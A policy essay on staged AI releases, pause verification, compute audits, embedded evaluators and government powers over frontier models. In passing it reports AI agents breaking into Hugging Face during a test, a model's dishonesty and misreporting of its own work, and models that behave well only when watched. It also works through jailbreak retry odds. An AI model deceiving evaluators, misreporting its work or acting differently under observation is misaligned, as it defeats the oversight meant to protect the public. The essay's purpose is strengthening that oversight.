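Outsiders still know little about how the company decided. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of such choices. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix what caused the failures. The successor will therefore need tests that its developers did not use in training. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that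 the published information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

### What a clean trial can prove

Suppose that a serious incident happens in a fraction p of all uses, and that the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no incident in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large n, it is

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

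If a trial group uses a model 3,000 times without a serious incident, the rate of serious incidents could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 uses. If the public then uses the model 100 million times a day, there could be up to 100,000 serious incidents a day. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial is too small to show this.

Larger trials lower the limit slowly. If none of the 54,000 coding tasks in Astra's simulation had raised a flag, the limit would have been 1 in 18,000, or about 5,600 incidents a day at the same volume. A company would need 300 million uses without an incident to lower the limit to one a day. That is three full days of worldwide use, which is more than any limited group can supply.

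If one serious incident occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1 in 630 for 3,000 uses. If the company then repairs the fault, it should restart the count from zero, because the earlier uses did not test the repaired system.

The real limit is usually higher than the one the formula gives. If a bank has the model sort the same kind of invoice 1,000 times, the last 999 add little information. With 300 customers and 3,000 uses, the effective n may be closer to 300, which gives a limit of 1 in 100. If the company's monitors catch only half of the incidents, the limit doubles.

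### Why attackers break the calculation

The formula assumes that later users resemble the early ones. Determined attackers don't, and vetting widens the difference because it is meant to keep them out of the trial. If one user in 100,000 is a capable attacker, even an unvetted group of 3,000 would have only a 3% chance of including one, while a million users would include about ten.

Attackers also keep trying. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would get past Astra's refusals with a probability of

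1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%.

For Sol, the figure would be over 99%. Astra's other filters would stop some of these attempts. Real attempts are also not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each refusal. Once someone finds a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it, so incidents can jump overnight after weeks with none.

An expert who spends a week trying to break the safeguards provides better evidence about attackers than a month of uneventful use by honest customers. The company should record how long experts take to break the safeguards, how much harm a successful jailbreak allows and how quickly staff can fix the weakness. It should also hire new testers for each stage of the release, since the previous team has probably used up its best ideas.

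### An illustrative calendar

The calendar below is for a model with strong hacking abilities. Its numbers are illustrative. Each step lasts at least the number of days shown, and longer if its condition hasn't been met by then.

| Days | Who has the model | Advance if | Hold if | Withdraw if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 50 company testers | Tests are complete and the model stays within its permissions | Results are unclear | The model deceives testers or tries to escape; retrain or cancel it |
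| 15–35 | Four outside teams and government testers | They have retested every serious repair | A repair is waiting for a retest | They find a dangerous ability that the safeguards cannot contain |
| 36–56 | 300 vetted defenders | Most serious flaws they found have repairs | Repairs are falling behind | Someone steals an account or passes on access |
| 57–76 | 30,000 customers, with full filters | 6 million uses pass without a serious incident | One incident occurs; find the cause and restart the count | A second incident has the same cause |
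| From 77 | 1% of all customers, then 10%, then everyone | Staff stop new jailbreaks within hours | Alerts arrive faster than staff can check them | A jailbreak allows serious harm and staff cannot block it |
| No date | Anyone, through open weights | Experts cannot do serious harm with the safeguards removed | There is any serious doubt | Impossible |

The 6 million uses would come from 30,000 customers each using the model ten times a day from day 57 to day 76. The limit would then be 1 in 2 million, or up to 50 serious incidents a day after general release. That may be acceptable if "serious" means a deleted folder, but plainly too many if it means a break-in at a hospital. The company has to define "serious" before the trial starts, or it will be tempted to reclassify incidents after they happen.

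This method fails for a model that could help someone make a deadly virus, so testers and outside experts have to supply nearly all the evidence. If they cannot, the company should remove that ability or stay at the second step.

Before day 57, staff should also rehearse withdrawing the new model by switching a test group back to the old one and checking that this stops agents already at work. Someone must have the authority to withdraw the model at any hour without calling a meeting.

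Eleven weeks is much longer than the limited stages of GPT-5.6 and Astra, and a company in a close race will object to the delay. It could shorten the schedule by giving outside evaluators the model in the first week, while its own staff are still testing. It could also release a version without the dangerous ability early, as OpenAI did, and keep the slower schedule for the full version. Cutting the customer trial from 20 days to five would also save time, but it would produce only a quarter of the evidence.

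### How staged release goes wrong

The worst failure is a leak of the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them publicly, which ended the staged release. A company that wants to be able to withdraw a model has to keep the weights on its own servers and let early users access the model there.

Unauthorised people can gain access to a model through stolen accounts even if its weights stay secure. Suppose each partner organisation has a 1% chance of losing control of an account during the trial. With 50 partners, the chance of at least one loss is about 39%, and with 500 it is over 99%. A company that follows OpenAI's advice and admits thousands of defenders should therefore expect some accounts to be stolen, and limit what any single account can do before someone notices.

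Early access also benefits the first partners, who can repair their own systems before others know about the flaws and build products while their competitors wait. OpenAI's plan gives priority to large security companies, cloud providers and banks because their work protects many others. That is a good reason, but these companies are also some of OpenAI's best potential customers. OpenAI proposes to work through security contractors and government programmes to help small hospitals, schools and water companies that could not run such a model themselves. AI companies could reduce suspicion of favouritism by publishing their criteria for admission and a date by which partners must share what they find. Governments can show favouritism too, and Amodei wants any system of official approval to include legal protection against it.

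Setting a release date in advance can lead a lab to widen access on schedule rather than on evidence. OpenAI promised Astra to all paying customers within days, when the first organisations had only just received it. If those organisations had reported a problem on the fourth day, OpenAI would have had to break a public promise in order to delay the wider release. It is better to announce the condition for the next step than its date. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a company can give up a planned launch, but OpenAI was still at the first step and had not yet promised customers a date.

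Rivals' releases also affect how long a pause is useful. GPT-5.4-Cyber arrived a week after Mythos Preview. If a rival releases an equivalent model without restrictions, a company protects hardly anyone by withholding its own, and it can reasonably move faster.

A company that wants to skip a step because a rival has released a similar model should first run both models through the same tests to check that they are equivalent. Otherwise each company can cite the other's launch to justify its own. GPT-5.4-Cyber, for example, was a version of an existing model that OpenAI had trained further for security work, with fewer restrictions on what it considers defensive activity, according to the website Circlo. OpenAI released it to vetted users, so the release did not show that the public already had access to capabilities like those of Mythos.

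### Why it works better against misuse

Staged release works fairly well against misuse, because a company that admits 300 people before 30,000 gives fewer possible attackers access while it learns.

A staged release does much less about a model that misbehaves on its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a company test, so adding customers slowly would not have stopped them.

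Good behaviour with small groups also doesn't prove much about a model that can detect when people are watching, because it could behave well at every step and badly only when it had more freedom. A trial with separate customers can miss what happens when many agents work together. Baronchelli says his research shows that group size can change how AI agents behave, even when each one seems safe alone. A company that plans to sell teams of agents should test whole teams before any customer gets one.

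The most important decision about these dangers therefore comes before the release calendar begins, when the company decides whether its own staff may use the model. The required alignment evaluation for Astra provides a check at that point, and a waiting period can allow more testing before the model helps to build its successor. Cancelling a release provides neither the check nor the extra testing time. OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers its dishonesty might have harmed, but a model that misreports its own work is also a poor choice for running a lab's experiments.

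## Checking and enforcing a pause

Anyone with an account can check a release pause. If the model is missing from the app and the price list, ordinary customers don't have it. Outsiders have very little evidence for checking the other kinds of pause. A data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering customers' questions, and its electricity use shows only that the chips are busy. Limits on internal use are even harder to observe, because staff can run a forbidden model on a few chips.

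In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the US government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Outsiders now depend mostly on what the companies choose to tell them.

### Accounting for a company's chips

Larsen and Dean want AI companies to publish regular accounts of how they use their computing power, and independent auditors to check those accounts. Lifland calls these accounts verified compute allocation disclosures, and producing one takes four steps.

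The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, it records the owner, chip type, time, code and data. It also records any agent that started the job and any further jobs the job started, because agents now launch many experiments themselves. For a customer's job, the company records the account, the model and the amount of text, and it keeps the conversation unless an agreement with the customer forbids this.

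Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100, and adds them up. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate capability research jobs from all others. The company also estimates how much of its computing capacity sat idle, for example because chips were broken, new or held in reserve.

The auditors then have to establish that the chips they can see are doing what the company reports, and that the company isn't using any chips they can't see, including chips that belong to someone else.

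Finally, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. It also publishes its method, its estimated error, any discrepancies that the auditors could not resolve, and short descriptions of about 30 projects that it did not count as capability research. It picks these projects at random, with each project's chance of being picked proportional to the computing it uses.

This sample could be quite effective. If a company has mislabelled a fraction f of the computing it draws from, the chance that at least one of 30 draws hits a mislabelled project is

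1 − (1 − f)³⁰.

For f = 10%, this probability is about 96%. For f = 2%, it is 45%, but if a company did this in 13 fortnightly reports, with a fresh sample each time, at least one of the projects would almost certainly be sampled. Someone would still have to recognise it as capability research from the company's own description.

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version is strong enough to verify a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies much more reason to cheat. Executives could lie, staff could deceive their own executives, and teams could gradually stretch the definition of safety work without anyone lying. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under that pressure.

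Auditors with this margin of error could enforce a cap on capability research much better than a ban. Suppose the 6% is a share of the company's total computing. A company with a 15% cap could then be using 21%. By Greenblatt's formula, with labour held constant, its software progress would be about 16% faster than if it kept to 15%, which is tolerable. But if a company that had spent 64% of its computing on capability research promised to stop altogether and secretly kept using 6%, it would still progress at roughly a third of its old pace. That somewhat overstates the problem, since AI researchers need chips too.

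Lifland argues that a waiting period also requires these accounts, because staff could otherwise use the new model on unmonitored chips. The auditor also has to distinguish the company's own computing jobs from its customers', and check that the company isn't using a publicly sold model, its own or a rival's, to do the research.

A pretraining pause is probably easier to verify, because a frontier run normally occupies a very large number of chips for weeks, which is hard to disguise. But this kind of pause also delays dangerous capabilities the least.

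### Evaluators who work inside the company

Computing records can show that a training run has stopped, but someone has to be on site to check whether the company has fixed what was wrong and whether its staff follow its safety rules.

Checking a pause is the job of embedded evaluators. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), their employee-like access lets them observe models during training, follow decisions about those models and speak to staff directly. Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo stands to benefit from this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator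 itself, but it is plainly right about that case, since OpenAI never planned to launch the model that did most of the damage.

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that checks just before a launch come under pressure to finish quickly, and that people can misuse or steal an unreleased model. She would rather have someone assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter.

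Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

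Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. It says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they assess. METR took no payment for its recent work at Anthropic. But Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and a firm with that much at stake in a partnership may hesitate to publish something that would end it.

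### What the evaluators can publish

When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it removed nothing. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that under newer terms Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still remove non-public information, but METR may then disclose the removal and whether any finding depends heavily on the missing information.

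METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is an example of an outside check on a lab. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were free to publish their main conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

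METR could also publish a disagreement. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The right to publish conclusions has some value here, because Anthropic would presumably have preferred a different conclusion about the threshold.

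Outsiders still can't check the reasoning behind the conclusions. Liam Byrne, who chairs a British House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

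In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence along with their overall judgment. Without the evidence, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and other companies learn too little to copy the safety measures that work. Cotra also doubts that "verifying" is the right word for most of the evaluators' work, since companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove.

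The objection applies to Anthropic's promise of better alignment, but not to a claim such as "we have not begun pretraining", which is either true or false. That claim is hard to check because computing and training records would prove it, and Anthropic gives both kinds of information as examples of what it can't share publicly. A computing disclosure would summarize the same information, so companies that fear helping their rivals are likely to resist it. They could more easily let evaluators confirm a few facts without showing the records.

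*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would cover how a company monitors its agents, what it permits the agents to do, and how well aligned its models are. GovAI also wants clear rules for raising the alarm. These matter especially for a pause, because one lasting six weeks could begin and end between two quarterly reports. If a company broke its promise in the second week, the evaluators would need to know whom to tell and how soon they could go public.

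### Who can force a company to pause

Evaluators can report a broken promise, but they can't stop a training run. The US government has so far used its power mainly on releases.

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which the government can access leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been on general release for three days. Anthropic could not restore the models until 1 July, 19 days later. AISN's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes this as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

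After that, companies had good reason to treat the government's requests as more than advice. That same month, OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the resulting system licensing in practice.

None of this lets officials pause training. The framework lets them examine a model shortly before its release, after the company has trained it and perhaps used it for months. The 30 days are counted back from the release date, so there is no date to count from if a company never plans to release the model.

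### What California and the EU require for internal models

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from that use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The law also bars retaliation against some employees who report dangers.

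But those summaries aren't automatically public, and a company must publish a report on a particular model only when it deploys that model to others. A release pause postpones that report. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes any model trained with less, however capable it is.

Its incident rules also have gaps. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have to meet another criterion, such as a model having deceived its developer and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

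SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't order anyone to pause. If a company's framework contains a firm condition for halting training, California could fine the company for ignoring it. This gives companies a reason to keep such conditions vague. Larsen and Dean suggest putting computing disclosures in the SB 53 framework at first, then moving them as soon as possible to financial reports or another place where false statements bring heavier penalties.

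Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends much more on sales. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to one of its explanatory recitals, the duties on developers of general-purpose models also don't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. The same recital states that models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, should always meet the relevant duties. Lawyers could therefore argue either way about whether the duties cover a frontier model that a company uses only in its own research.

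Once a company sells such a model in Europe, it must assess the risks from the model's development as well as its use, and protect the model against theft. The European Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn. These powers are substantial, but a company may avoid most of them by not releasing its best model.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei wants federal law to cover earlier stages of a model's development. His November essay sets out five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Companies would have to assess the risks of both training and using a new frontier model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release if any of these posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

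This is broader than what Anthropic asked for in June, when Amodei's earlier framework referred to blocking or deterring "deployment". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a draft bill that came between the two. Under the draft, the government could block a release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses very similar figures to define a catastrophic risk.

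That test would work poorly for training. A model that doesn't exist yet can hardly pose an imminent danger, and by the time it does, the company has finished training it. The test also might not have allowed the government to stop OpenAI's work after the incidents of July or September, because they killed nobody. A power to block training needs a lower threshold, such as evidence that the company can't contain the models it already has.

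Congress may not pass AI regulation soon. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) predicts that legislation will become more likely when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could oppose a bill.

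### Arbitrary decisions and legal authority

The events of June gave critics a good example of what can go wrong. The newsletter Interconnects AI predicts that releases will be "judged on vibes by an executive branch with minimal technical talent". Toner has a similar worry about rushed checks. Companies also can't prepare for a test they haven't seen, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

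The legal basis is also doubtful. Congress wrote export controls to govern what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, and an American using an American model at home involves neither. The 2018 export control law also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of government agencies, so a company has few ways to challenge an order it thinks is unfair. A government could use such a power against a company it dislikes, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from a real safety concern.

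Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". At a minimum, officials would have to publish the standard and give written reasons, and companies would need a quick way to appeal. Lifland doubts that any process can remove contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so poor, but still wants the government to have the power because companies are even less likely to weigh the risks in the public's interest.

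That seems right for emergencies. For a slowdown lasting months, fixed rules such as a computing cap or a waiting period leave officials less to decide and companies less to argue about. Someone would still have to set the numbers, but only once, in public and for every company.

### Six questions about any announced pause

1. Which activity stops, and for which model?
2. What continues, and where do the staff and chips go?
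3. Would the company have stopped anyway?
4. What has to happen before it restarts, and who decides?
5. Who outside the company can check, and what may they publish?
6. What does the company lose if it breaks its word?

Anthropic's 30 November announcement does well on the first question because Amodei named one activity, pretraining, and one model. On the second, the staff transfer Rojas reports is a real loss, but continuing research can use the spare chips.

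The third question has no clear answer. Ortutay reports that no incident forced the delay, which suggests that Anthropic chose it freely but also makes it hard to rule out that the schedule would have slipped anyway. The answer to the fourth question is weak because Anthropic has set no public test for restarting.

METR's staff are well placed to answer the fifth question. They could ask to see the training schedule and the largest jobs now running, then publish one sentence on whether pretraining had begun. Rivals would learn almost nothing from it that they don't already know from Amodei's essay. In January, METR could publish a second statement on what had improved, though Anthropic might want to redact more of that one.

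No law requires the delay, so Anthropic could legally change its mind at any time. Starting early without disclosing it would be riskier. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them about something important to its value, which may well include the date of its next model.
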